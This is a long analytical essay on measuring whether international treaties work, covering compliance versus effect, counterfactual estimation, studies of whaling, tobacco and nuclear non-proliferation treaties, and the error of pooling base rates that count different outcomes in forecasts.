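The international whaling treaties show that a treaty can have high compliance and little effect. For most of their history, they set the total annual catch at roughly the level the whaling industry wanted. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but the number of whales collapsed. Raustiala concludes that the quotas changed almost nothing, because they matched what whalers were already doing.

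Even the compliance record was wrong. Chayes and Chayes wrote in 1993 that the parties had fully complied with the quotas, but by 2000 Raustiala was reporting new evidence that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch figures and may have exceeded its quotas by a large amount. Undetected violations had been counted as compliance, the error that the detection formula in the previous section describes.

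The Soviet deception also complicates the claim that the quotas matched demand. If Soviet whalers caught much more than the quota, the Soviet Union wanted more whales than the treaty allowed, and the limit was stricter for it than the overall figures suggest. It appears to have dealt with the limit by lying about its catch. Raustiala's explanation still works for the other parties.

Whaling later provided some support for the enforcement school. Appeals to Japan in the International Whaling Commission failed for years, and it agreed to join a temporary halt to whaling only when the United States threatened trade sanctions. The halt required far more of Japan than the old quotas had.

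### Missed targets that still change conduct

A treaty can also work even when its parties miss their targets. One of Raustiala's clearest examples comes from American domestic law. In the late 1980s Los Angeles exceeded the federal limit on ozone pollution on as many as 180 days a year. By 1999 the estimate was fewer than 60. The city was still breaking the limit, but its air was much cleaner, and Raustiala thinks the Clean Air Act was partly responsible.

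Montana provided something closer to an experiment in the 1990s, when it replaced its daytime speed limit with a rule that drivers should go at a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of drivers going above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. Most drivers hardly changed their speed, which suggests that the old limit had mainly restrained the fastest ones. The increase may overstate the effect, because most of the very fast drivers came from other states and some may have come to Montana to speed.

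Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, gives several reasons why treaties could be effective even when compliance is low. A government that knows it will fall short may still join a treaty to get foreign aid or to put pressure on its successors. Many environmental treaties punish deliberate violations but offer help to states that try and fail, so a state has reason to move towards a target it can't yet reach. A state may also break a rule to renegotiate it, which is different from ignoring the treaty.

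Meyer suggests that human rights treaties may often have a large effect despite low compliance. His essay shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. A country that signs a human rights treaty and continues to torture prisoners may be slowly improving, or it may have signed for appearances, and its compliance record looks the same in both cases.

Whether a country complies with a treaty does not show how much the treaty changed its behavior. Suppose a country would emit 100 units of a pollutant without a treaty and emits 85 with it, so the treaty has reduced emissions by 15 units. The country complies if the treaty's limit is 90 and fails to comply if the limit is 70, but the effect is 15 units either way. Now suppose the country would have emitted 85 anyway, perhaps because of a recession. It still complies with a limit of 90, but the treaty has had no effect.

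| Emissions without the treaty | Limit | Actual emissions | Complied? | Depth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 85 | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 70 | 85 | No | 30 | 15 |
| 85 | 90 | 85 | Yes | −5 | 0 |
| 85 | 70 | 85 | No | 15 | 0 |

The negative depth in the third row means that the limit was looser than what the country would have done anyway. Meyer describes a real example, Russia under the Kyoto Protocol. This climate treaty, agreed in 1997, measured each country's emissions against their 1990 level. The Russian economy collapsed soon after 1990, so the country's emissions had already fallen a great deal by the time it ratified the treaty.

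In every row, the effect equals the depth plus the margin by which actual emissions are below the limit:

effect = (emissions without the treaty − limit) + (limit − actual emissions)

The margin is negative when a country misses its target. In the second row, the depth is 30 and the country misses its target by 15, so the effect is 15. A compliance rate reflects only whether each party's margin is negative, not the size of the margin or the depth.

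### Should researchers stop measuring compliance?

In *Against Compliance*, Lisa Martin argued that scholars who study the effects of institutions should drop compliance as a central concept. Putnam (2020), in *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*, presents Martin's argument in order to dispute it. According to Martin, policymakers rarely care about compliance for its own sake. They want lower tariffs, less torture or better treatment of women, and researchers can measure these directly. Compliance also misses a treaty's influence on states outside it, which have no obligations to meet. Martin holds that more careful measurement would not solve these problems, because researchers would still be measuring the wrong thing.

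Howse and Teitel (2010) raised similar doubts before Martin, arguing in *Beyond Compliance* that judging international law by whether states follow its rules gives a distorted picture of what it does.

Putnam agrees that compliance is a poor measure of effect but thinks that dropping it goes too far. Law works by drawing a line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, so a researcher who ignores that line can't explain what the law contributed. She also objects to treating compliance only as a yes-or-no matter, since researchers can record how far a state is from the line and whether it is moving towards or away from it. Informed people can disagree about where a treaty draws the line, and she regards that disagreement as part of the politics worth studying.

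Another reason to track violations is that other states react to them. Chayes and Chayes argued that if the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence without the ABM Treaty, the United States would have made a limited military or political response. The same defence built in violation of the treaty, they argued, would have damaged relations in every area. Because the conduct would be identical in both cases, only a record of compliance would explain the difference in the reaction.

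Martin has the better argument about how to measure a treaty's effect. Even Putnam's more detailed version of compliance gives only the margin by which a state meets or misses its obligations, and a researcher can't infer the treaty's effect from that margin without knowing what the state would have done otherwise. But Putnam is right that researchers should still measure compliance, which affects how parties treat each other and sometimes, as with the INF Treaty, whether they stay in the treaty.

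### Using a compliance rate in a forecast

A past compliance rate is the right starting point for forecasting compliance with a new treaty if the past treaties were about as demanding. Suppose states comply with 90 undemanding treaties 95% of the time and with 10 demanding ones 50% of the time. The overall rate is 90.5%, so a forecaster who applied it to a new, demanding treaty would rate compliance as almost twice as likely as it is. Before choosing a reference class for an accord that limits computing power, a forecaster should therefore compare the limit with how much developers were planning to use.

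Even the 50% figure may be too high for an unusually demanding treaty. The figure comes from agreements governments were willing to sign, probably because they thought they could keep them. If political pressure pushes governments into a treaty they would normally have avoided, the past record will be a less reliable guide.

A compliance rate can also help to estimate effect when there is a good estimate of depth. A party that complies has changed its conduct by at least the treaty's depth, since its margin is zero or better. In the first row of the table, a depth of 10 and the fact that the country complied are enough to show that the treaty cut emissions by at least 10. If the country missed a limit with a depth of 30, we would know only that the effect was less than 30, and it may have been zero. These bounds depend on the counterfactual. If the country would have emitted 92 without the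 treaty instead of 100, the guaranteed effect falls from 10 to 2.

When nobody can estimate a treaty's depth, compliance at an inconvenient moment is more informative than average compliance over many easy years. A reply to Martin on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points to research on such moments, including a study of compliance after a different party takes power. A new government did not choose the treaty, so it is less likely to be complying only because the treaty requires what it already wanted to do.

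Continued compliance after a change of government doesn't always show that a country would keep to a treaty when doing so is hard. Reagan kept to the SALT II limits he inherited from Carter, but mostly in years when they did little to constrain the United States, so his compliance is a poor guide to how the country would treat a demanding accord.

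## How the effects of treaties are measured and what has been found

The emissions examples above assumed that we know what a country would have emitted without a treaty. For a real treaty, researchers have to estimate this, usually by comparing parties with non-parties, projecting earlier trends forward, matching similar countries or asking experts. All of these methods can give badly wrong estimates when the states that join a treaty already differed from the others.

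### Ways to estimate a counterfactual

The simplest method is to compare parties with non-parties. Suppose that 60 states have little interest in a certain weapon and each has a 1% chance of seeking it in a given year, while 40 others want it more and each have a 10% chance. If 54 of the less interested states and 10 of the more interested ones join a treaty against the weapon, an average of 2.4% of parties and 8.5% of non-parties will seek it each year, even if the treaty has no effect.

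The bias can also make a treaty with no effect look harmful. If repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win favour abroad, members may have worse records than non-members.

Another reason non-parties are an unreliable benchmark is that a treaty can change their conduct too. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, point out that a treaty may shift norms everywhere, including in countries that never joined, in which case comparing parties with non-parties understates its effect. They also note that strict rules in one country can push companies into countries with looser ones. If those countries are non-parties, the comparison overstates what the treaty achieved overall.

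A before-and-after study compares each state with its own past, usually by extending the earlier trend. Lasting differences between states then matter less, but anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the treaty. Helm and Sprinz (1999) point out that economic collapse could account for nearly all of the fall in Eastern Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions after the 1985 protocol to cut them. Selection is also a problem, because a government may join a treaty just after deciding to change its policy, in which case the trend would have changed without the treaty.

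Many studies combine the two methods and compare changes among different groups of states over the same years. *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt 2026), for example, covers six international environmental organizations from 2008 to 2018 and finds that member countries had less fine-particle air pollution when the organizations did their own jobs better. The evidence supports little more than a correlation, given the objections in the reviews published with the article. One referee of an earlier draft wrote that this kind of comparison removes bias only if the other causes of pollution do not change over time and the effect is the same in every country. Another noted that several East Asian governments had brought in tough air pollution policies during the same period. A third doubted that three of the six organizations should affect this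 kind of pollution much, since they worked mainly on other problems.

Matching pairs each party with a non-party that looked similar beforehand, for example in wealth, alliances and military rivalries. Researchers can also match on the estimated chance that a state would join, given those features. The method fails when states differ in ways that nobody can observe, such as a secret wish for nuclear weapons. It also needs enough non-parties, and by 2019 only 13 members of the United Nations were outside the tobacco convention.

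Experts can draw on knowledge that is in no dataset, such as what a ministry was planning before the negotiations began. But like statisticians, they can't observe what would have happened without the treaty, and those who have spent their careers on a treaty may overrate it. Averaging their answers won't remove this bias if they all share it.

### The Helm and Sprinz score

A treaty that cuts emissions by 15 units has done well if 20 was possible and poorly if 60 was. Helm and Sprinz therefore measure how much of the possible improvement a treaty achieved:

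score = (actual performance − no-treaty performance) ÷ (best achievable performance − no-treaty performance)

If emissions would be 100 without a treaty, are 85 with it and could be 40 at best, the score is (85 − 100) ÷ (40 − 100), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the treaty changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything it could. The best achievable result is what countries would choose if each took account of the damage its pollution does to the others.

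The score depends heavily on the counterfactual. The table keeps actual emissions at 85 and the best result at 40.

| Estimated emissions without the treaty | Score |
|---|---|
| 110 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.10 |
| 85 | 0 |
| 80 | −0.13 |

Overestimating the no-treaty emissions by about a tenth, at 100 instead of 90, more than doubles the score.

Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to the 1985 sulphur protocol, which required its parties to cut emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Research teams in ten countries asked officials, environmental campaigners and academics what would have happened without the agreement. An experienced specialist answered the same questions for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. Across all the countries, including some that had not signed, the estimates implied a cut of 41% without the treaty. The actual cut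 was 49% and the best achievable cut was 62%, which gives a score of 0.39.

A compliance study would have found that Europe easily beat the 30% target. But experts estimated that countries would have cut 41% without the agreement. The target's depth was therefore negative, and the agreement accounted for only about 8 of the 49 percentage points cut. If the true no-treaty cut was 45%, the score falls to about 0.24.

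The score can also differ widely between countries where the agreement had similar effects. The agreement added an estimated 6 percentage points to the cut in emissions in Britain and 7 in Russia. But Britain scored 0.14 and Russia 0.86, because the best achievable cut was 71% for Britain and only 53% for Russia. A forecaster who wants to know how much a treaty will change conduct should use the percentage points, since the score measures how much of the problem remains.

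The score for a companion agreement on nitrogen oxides was 0.31, but that figure relies on only one specialist's estimates. For both agreements, Helm and Sprinz calculated the best achievable result partly from the no-treaty estimates, reasoning that what a country would do on its own shows how much it values cleaner air. An error in the no-treaty estimates therefore changes both ends of the scale.

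Oran Young, a prominent scholar of environmental agreements, criticized Helm and Sprinz's whole approach. They define the no-treaty outcome as what happens when each country does what is best for itself, given what the others do. Young thought this was a worst case, so using it would exaggerate what treaties achieve. He also thought it ignored population growth, technology and other forces, and he argued that people will never agree on what the best outcome is. A treaty could also score well while doing more harm than good if its side effects were bad enough.

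Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied in 2003 in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. They accepted that the theory can predict several different no-treaty outcomes without showing which is likely, but denied that it must predict the least cooperative one, since governments may care about more than their material interests. They also agreed that the model leaves out important causes, but said the same is true of virtually every theory in political science. That is fair, but it is little help to anyone who needs the number. In practice the estimates come from the interviews, which therefore matter more than the theory.

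### A review of 224 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab, a research group at York University in Toronto, published the broadest study of treaty effects so far, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effect statistically, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

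Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. The combined results for environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes, most notably the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Studies of that convention found more child labour, worse human rights practices and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, part of the apparent harm could be due to which governments joined and when.

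The review defined an intended effect broadly. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), which set out the plan in advance, included any measurable outcome related to health or the conditions that shape it, such as armed conflict, poverty, trade and human rights. The outcome could be a change in people, places, products or policies. Both a new tobacco tax and a fall in lung cancer would therefore qualify, even though the tax only implements a treaty. The plan treated all outcomes as equally important.

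An effect also did not have to be the treaty's main purpose. Poirier and Hoffman credit GATT, a treaty about trade barriers, with reducing child labour and easing migration to new member countries, two of the largest intended effects on social and civil liberties. "Intended" seems to have meant a change in a desirable direction, which is a looser test than whether the parties did more of what the treaty requires.

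To combine such different outcomes, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. This puts child labour and carbon emissions on one scale, but a z-statistic depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the effect. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another cuts it by 20%, with a standard error of 20 points. The first has a z-statistic of 4 and the second only 1, although its estimated effect is twenty times as large. The trade result is therefore good evidence that those treaties have some effect, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how large that effect is.

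The review found positive results in one field in six, but this 17% is a share of fields, not of treaties. Nobody counted the treaties that worked, which would have required a rule for how large an effect has to be to count as success. An average effect close to zero could come from ten treaties that each had no effect, or from five that cut a harm by a fifth and five that raised it by a fifth. A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the data were too poor to detect an effect. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", though their title leaves out the second possibility.

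The 53 treaties are also a tiny, unrepresentative sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. Researchers study treaties that are famous or have good data, and a treaty with ten studies can affect the average more than a treaty with one.

The review is even weaker on arms control. It covers 53 treaties across six fields, an average of about nine per field. It included only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes bilateral agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as SALT II and the INF Treaty. Studies also had to measure an outcome related to health or social conditions, so a study of how many missiles a treaty removed might not have qualified.

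### Enforcement, size and timing

Hoffman's team also compared treaties by design and found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with larger effects. Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility that a court, committee or other legal authority will impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

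This favours Downs and his colleagues over the managerial school, which emphasised transparency. But governments that are already determined to change may be more willing to accept penalty clauses, so the clauses could accompany larger effects without causing them. Trade and finance treaties also complicate the comparison, because they worked with or without such clauses. One possible reason is that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty has no formal penalty.

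Too few treaties have been studied well to support Poirier and Hoffman's further claim that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

Treaties negotiated among fewer countries seemed to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Effects were largest in studies that measured from the date of signing. Studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman's team takes this to mean that negotiation and publicity change behaviour more than legal duties do. The pattern would also appear if governments adjust as soon as they sign, because a study that starts measuring years later treats the changed behaviour as the baseline. Under either explanation, a treaty can affect conduct before it is in force, as SALT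 II may have done.

### The tobacco convention

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It promotes measures such as tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places, warning labels and advertising bans. Earlier research had shown that these policies reduce smoking when countries carry them out fully. Hoffman and colleagues asked whether the treaty itself had reduced smoking.

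To measure the effect of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, researchers collected cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. Since nearly every country had joined the treaty, they could not rely on non-parties for comparison, so they used the parties' own past to build two estimates of what consumption would have been without it. The first extended the trend from before 2003. The second was a forecast based on each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development.

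Neither comparison showed that the treaty had sped up the worldwide decline in smoking, which had begun around 1985. After 2003, the yearly change in consumption was 24 cigarettes per adult higher than under the earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 lower to 49 higher. In 2008, people smoked 150 more cigarettes per adult than forecast. Only a gap of 364 or more would have fallen outside the model's 95% range, so the data are consistent with effects ranging from a reduction of about 200 cigarettes per adult to an increase of about 500. The result was the same when the researchers measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the treaty became binding on each country.

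The world average combines opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. The treaty may have helped in rich countries while pushing tobacco companies to sell harder in poorer ones. But other changes may also have contributed: the European Union was requiring new members to adopt strict tobacco controls, and rising incomes in Asia were making cigarettes easier to afford. The forecast accounted for economic conditions, but only on the assumption that they would affect smoking after 2003 as they had before.

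Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that ten years may also be too short to show an effect. Their data left out chewing and loose-leaf tobacco, and total consumption does not show how many people quit smoking, which matters more for health than smoking less. Even so, the study makes a large, quick worldwide effect unlikely. An analyst who counted ratifications or new tobacco laws would have judged the convention a great success.

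### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

More than 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS. Most of those countries never tried to build them, so this record alone doesn't show how much proliferation the treaty has prevented.

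CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to separate the treaty's effect from its members' lack of interest in nuclear weapons. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire them, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The most careful estimate of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect comes from the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who used matching in a 2016 study. They estimated each country's chance of ratifying the treaty in each year from its measurable characteristics, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If the comparison is fair, membership reduced the chance by about 5.5 percentage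 points, or more than four-fifths.

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any such study can settle the question. Some countries joined because they had no interest in the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions put it out of reach. Membership restrained only the second group, but both groups had reason to say they didn't want the bomb, so no dataset can separate them. In some countries, a later government may also have wanted the bomb but felt trapped by its predecessor's signature, because leaving would have revealed its plans. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, though smaller ones could still shrink the estimated effect a good deal.

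Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and governments hide when their programmes start and stop. Recoding a handful of cases can therefore change a study's conclusion.

Historians can look for the missing information in archives. *To Go Nuclear or Not*, published in The National Interest, studied West Germany and Australia during the Cold War and concluded that the treaty had no effect on either country's decision. It argues that the treaty was neither necessary nor sufficient to keep West Germany non-nuclear. A treaty can make a decision to build nuclear weapons less likely without being necessary or sufficient to prevent it, so this is a demanding test. Two American allies are also a small sample, and the treaty may have mattered more elsewhere.

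The treaty probably had some effect, but 5.5 points a year is better treated as a high estimate than a central one, because the states that most wanted nuclear weapons had the strongest reason not to join.

### Which treaties have usable estimates

The evidence is best for trade and finance treaties. Governments have recorded trade for decades, countries joined at different times, and many studies agree at least on the direction of the effect. For pollution, there are estimates in real units, such as the 8 percentage points for sulphur, but these may depend on interviews and come from a few well-measured agreements. Researchers have also studied human rights treaties statistically, but countries join them for such mixed reasons that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

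There are very few usable estimates of the effects of arms control treaties. Those for the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly concern whether states without nuclear weapons try to get them, which is a poor guide to whether states that already have them will accept limits. The effect of the Biological Weapons Convention is still disputed. A treaty between two superpowers has no comparable non-parties against which to measure its effect.

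The most practical counterfactual for those treaties is what each side was planning when it signed. For example, NATO's deployment plans are a reasonable guide to what it would have stationed in Europe in the late 1980s without the INF Treaty. Such plans can support an estimate for a few years after signing, but they become less useful as governments and threats change.

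## How a combined forecast fails when its sources count different outcomes

The easiest figure to find may be a survival rate for one kind of treaty, a compliance rate for another and an estimate of effect for a third. A forecaster who averages these figures is combining base rates that count different outcomes. The average looks like an ordinary probability, but it matches the probability of any one outcome only by luck. Better weights and more data do not solve this problem.

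### The pooling formula

Suppose a forecaster uses *n* reference classes. Class *i* has a base rate *rᵢ* and a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. The pool is

pool = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Statisticians call this a linear pool. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that a simple average with equal weights is hard to beat. It begins with Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight. Averaging works when some guesses are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. But everyone was guessing the weight of the same ox. If a third of them had guessed its height and another third its age, the average would have been useless, even if each guess was accurate.

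Base rates that are pooled must also measure the same outcome. If each *rᵢ* is the share of agreements in class *i* that had a given outcome, the pool is the chance of that outcome for an agreement that has probability *wᵢ* of behaving like those in class *i*. But if *r₁* is a survival rate and *r₂* is a compliance rate, the pool is not the chance of any one outcome.

Two rates with the same label can count different things, as the estimates of alliance reliability did. The rates in a pool therefore need the same definition, unit and time span. Effectiveness rates also need a threshold for how much conduct must change to count.

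Some forecasters now leave this step to AI. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that asked a language model to think of several reference classes, estimate a probability for each, and combine the estimates according to how informative each class was. The prompt did not ask the model to check that the classes counted the same outcome.

### The error of a mixed pool

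Let *uᵢ* be the rate the forecaster used for class *i*, and *vᵢ* the rate for the outcome the forecaster wanted. The error is the pool they calculated minus the pool they should have calculated:

error = Σ wᵢuᵢ − Σ wᵢvᵢ = Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)

Each class contributes to the error its weight times the gap between the rate the forecaster used and the rate for the right outcome. A class for which the forecaster used the right outcome contributes nothing. The formula does not include the number of past agreements, so the error would be just as large if every rate came from ten thousand cases.

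The following rates are invented. For each class of agreement, they give the share still in force after ten years, the share that all parties complied with over those years, and the share that changed conduct by at least an agreed amount.

| Invented rates | Survival | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons bans | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Bilateral arms limits | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
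| Trade agreements | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Equal-weight pool** | **0.77** | **0.72** | **0.52** |

Each number in the bottom row is a proper forecast of one outcome. Suppose a forecaster has only a survival rate for bans (0.95), a compliance rate for arms limits (0.75) and an effectiveness rate for trade agreements (0.70). Pooling these with equal weights gives 0.80, which is higher than every number in the bottom row.

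The size of the error depends on which outcome the forecaster wanted.

| Rate used | Gap if survival was wanted | Gap if compliance was wanted | Gap if effectiveness was wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans, 0.95 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.65 |
| Arms limits, 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Trade, 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |
| **Error of the pool** | **+0.03** | **+0.08** | **+0.28** |

The combined forecast of 0.80 is nearly right for survival, because the gaps for arms limits and trade partly cancel, but it is far too high for effectiveness. The forecaster cannot work out the error from the combined forecast alone, because that would take the missing rates.

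There are six ways to take one outcome from each class without using any outcome twice. They give pools from 0.53 to 0.80, even though the treaties and weights are the same. One of the six happens to equal the correct survival pool.

Adjusting the weights can move the forecast in the wrong direction, even when the forecaster makes a sensible judgment about which treaties the accord resembles. Suppose the forecaster decides that the new accord most resembles a weapons ban, and gives bans a weight of 0.6 and the other two classes 0.2 each. The mixed pool rises from 0.80 to 0.86. But bans have the lowest effectiveness rate in the example, so the correct effectiveness pool falls from 0.52 to 0.43.

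### The same mistake in medicine

Medical statisticians face this problem when they combine clinical trials. Many cancer trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse. Some researchers compare the groups as originally assigned and ignore the switching. Others estimate what would have happened if nobody had switched. Both approaches are legitimate, but they measure different effects.

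Metcalfe, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025) simulated meta-analyses that combine trials that ignore switching with trials that adjust for it, in *Estimands and their implications for evidence synthesis for oncology*. They generated 10,000 sets of eight trials for each scenario and calculated the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death in the two groups and is lower when the drug works better. In one scenario, 75% of the comparison group switched to the drug. The pooled ratio averaged 0.66 when every trial ignored switching and 0.41 when every trial adjusted for it.

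When the pooled estimate was meant to measure the effect ignoring switching, it was too low by 0.03 if two of the eight trials adjusted for switching, and by 0.16 if six did. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials, did not correct this. When the drug did nothing, the two effects were identical and mixing them caused very little bias. The error formula gives the same result, because every *uᵢ* then equals *vᵢ*.

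Differences of this size can change decisions. Metcalfe and colleagues cite the British assessment of the cancer drug pazopanib, in which handling switching differently raised the ratio from 0.563 to 0.636, and the drug was no longer cost-effective. *Treatment switching in evidence synthesis in oncology*, a review of cancer meta-analyses in the respected Cochrane Library, found that these also made the mistake of pooling estimates of possibly different effects without considering how this affected the result.

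In *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials*, Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues (2025) call such a pool "an ambiguous average with dubious applicability". They recommend choosing the exact quantity first, then using only trials that estimate it. This requires reading definitions, because trials may use the same name for different quantities or different names for the same one. Three diabetes trials they examined used different names, including "de-jure" and "efficacy", for essentially the same quantity.

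They also acknowledge that a narrower question leaves fewer trials to combine. The problem is worse for treaties, because a forecaster who insists on effectiveness rates may have no usable reference class for arms control.

### Misread uncertainty and forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters usually treat disagreement between sources as a reason to be less certain. Wang and colleagues give the formula for the variance of a linear pool. If source *i* has an average of *μᵢ* and a variance of *σᵢ²*, then

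variance of the pool = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − pool)²

The first sum measures the uncertainty within each source, and the second measures the disagreement between them. The second belongs in the formula only if the sources all estimate the same outcome.

In an invented example, three studies of weapons bans report exactly correct rates of 0.95 for survival, 0.60 for compliance and 0.30 for effectiveness. A forecaster who took all three as estimates of how often bans succeed would get an average of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and would conclude that experts have little idea how well bans work. Further research would not bring the rates closer together, because they measure different outcomes.

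Mixing outcomes can also make a forecast look too certain. The three rates in the mixed pool (0.95, 0.75 and 0.70) have a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the three effectiveness rates (0.30, 0.55 and 0.70). A forecaster who wanted to predict effectiveness but used the mixed pool would therefore give a probability that was much too high, with more confidence than the effectiveness rates would justify.

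The mixed forecast is also impossible to score. A common measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no event is the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 0.50 scores 0.25. Suppose the forecast is 0.80, and after ten years the accord is still in force but has not changed anyone's conduct.

| What the forecast was about | Outcome | Squared error of 0.80 |
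|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 0.04 |
| Effectiveness | 0 | 0.64 |

Nobody can say whether the forecast was very good or very bad, because it had no resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. Without them, a forecaster could later sincerely believe they had meant survival.

Choosing the criteria afterwards doesn't help. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the squared error will average

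p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

over many similar cases. The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the square of the forecast's error. If the equal-weight pools in the example are the true probabilities, a forecast of 0.80 will average 0.18 when judged on survival and 0.33 when judged on effectiveness. The same forecaster would look skilled by one standard and worse than a coin toss by the other. They also could not learn from the scores which weights to change.

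Researchers who test forecasters try to remove vague questions first. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check each question for clear and precise resolution criteria, and discarded those that failed. A question about whether a treaty will "work" should fail such a check.

### The chance that all three happen

Someone who wants a single number may want the probability that an accord survives, its parties comply and it changes their conduct. This joint probability is well defined, but neither a pool that mixes the three outcomes nor an average of the three correct pools, one for each outcome, will give it.

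Multiplying the rates of survival, compliance and effectiveness for weapons bans in the example gives 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.17. This is the chance of all three outcomes only if they are independent, so that knowing one doesn't change the chance of the others. There are reasons to doubt that they are. A violation can lead a party to withdraw, as happened with the INF Treaty, so treaties that are complied with are more likely to survive. Treaties that require little are easy to comply with but change little, so compliance can be higher among less effective treaties.

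Without information about how the outcomes overlap, the three rates give only a range for the joint probability. It can't be higher than the lowest rate or lower than the sum of the rates minus 2, or zero if that is negative. For bans the range is 0 to 0.30. Out of 100 bans, only 30 changed conduct, so at most 30 can have all three outcomes. But parties failed to comply with 40, and those could include all 30 effective bans if parties missed demanding targets but still changed their conduct, in which case no ban would have all three outcomes.

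| Invented rates | Product, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons bans | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Bilateral arms limits | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trade agreements | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| **Equal-weight pool** | **0.28** | **0.12** | **0.50** |

The mixed pool of 0.80 is well above this range. It is also too high for any definition of success that requires survival, compliance or a change in conduct, since the pools for those outcomes are 0.77, 0.72 and 0.52. It is too low to be the chance that at least one of the three happens. In each class, that chance is at least as high as the highest of the three rates, and these highest rates average 0.85.

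To get one number instead of a range, a forecaster needs conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one outcome when another has already happened. Write *S* for survival, *C* for compliance and *E* for effectiveness, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(S and C and E) = P(S) × P(C | S) × P(E | S and C)

Suppose that 95 of the 100 bans survive, that the parties comply with 57 of those 95, and that 24 of those 57 change conduct. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.42, or 0.24. The last rate is 0.42 instead of 0.30 because bans that survive and have compliant parties are more likely here than other bans to change conduct. If they were less likely to change conduct, the product would be below 0.17.

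The order of the chain makes no difference to the result, so a forecaster can start with whichever outcome has the best data.

Paleka and colleagues used rules like these, including the limits for two events and the three-step chain, to test whether AI forecasters gave consistent probabilities. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules, including those on conditional probability. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them consistent didn't improve its accuracy. Similarly, following the chain prevents contradictions, but its probabilities can still be wrong.

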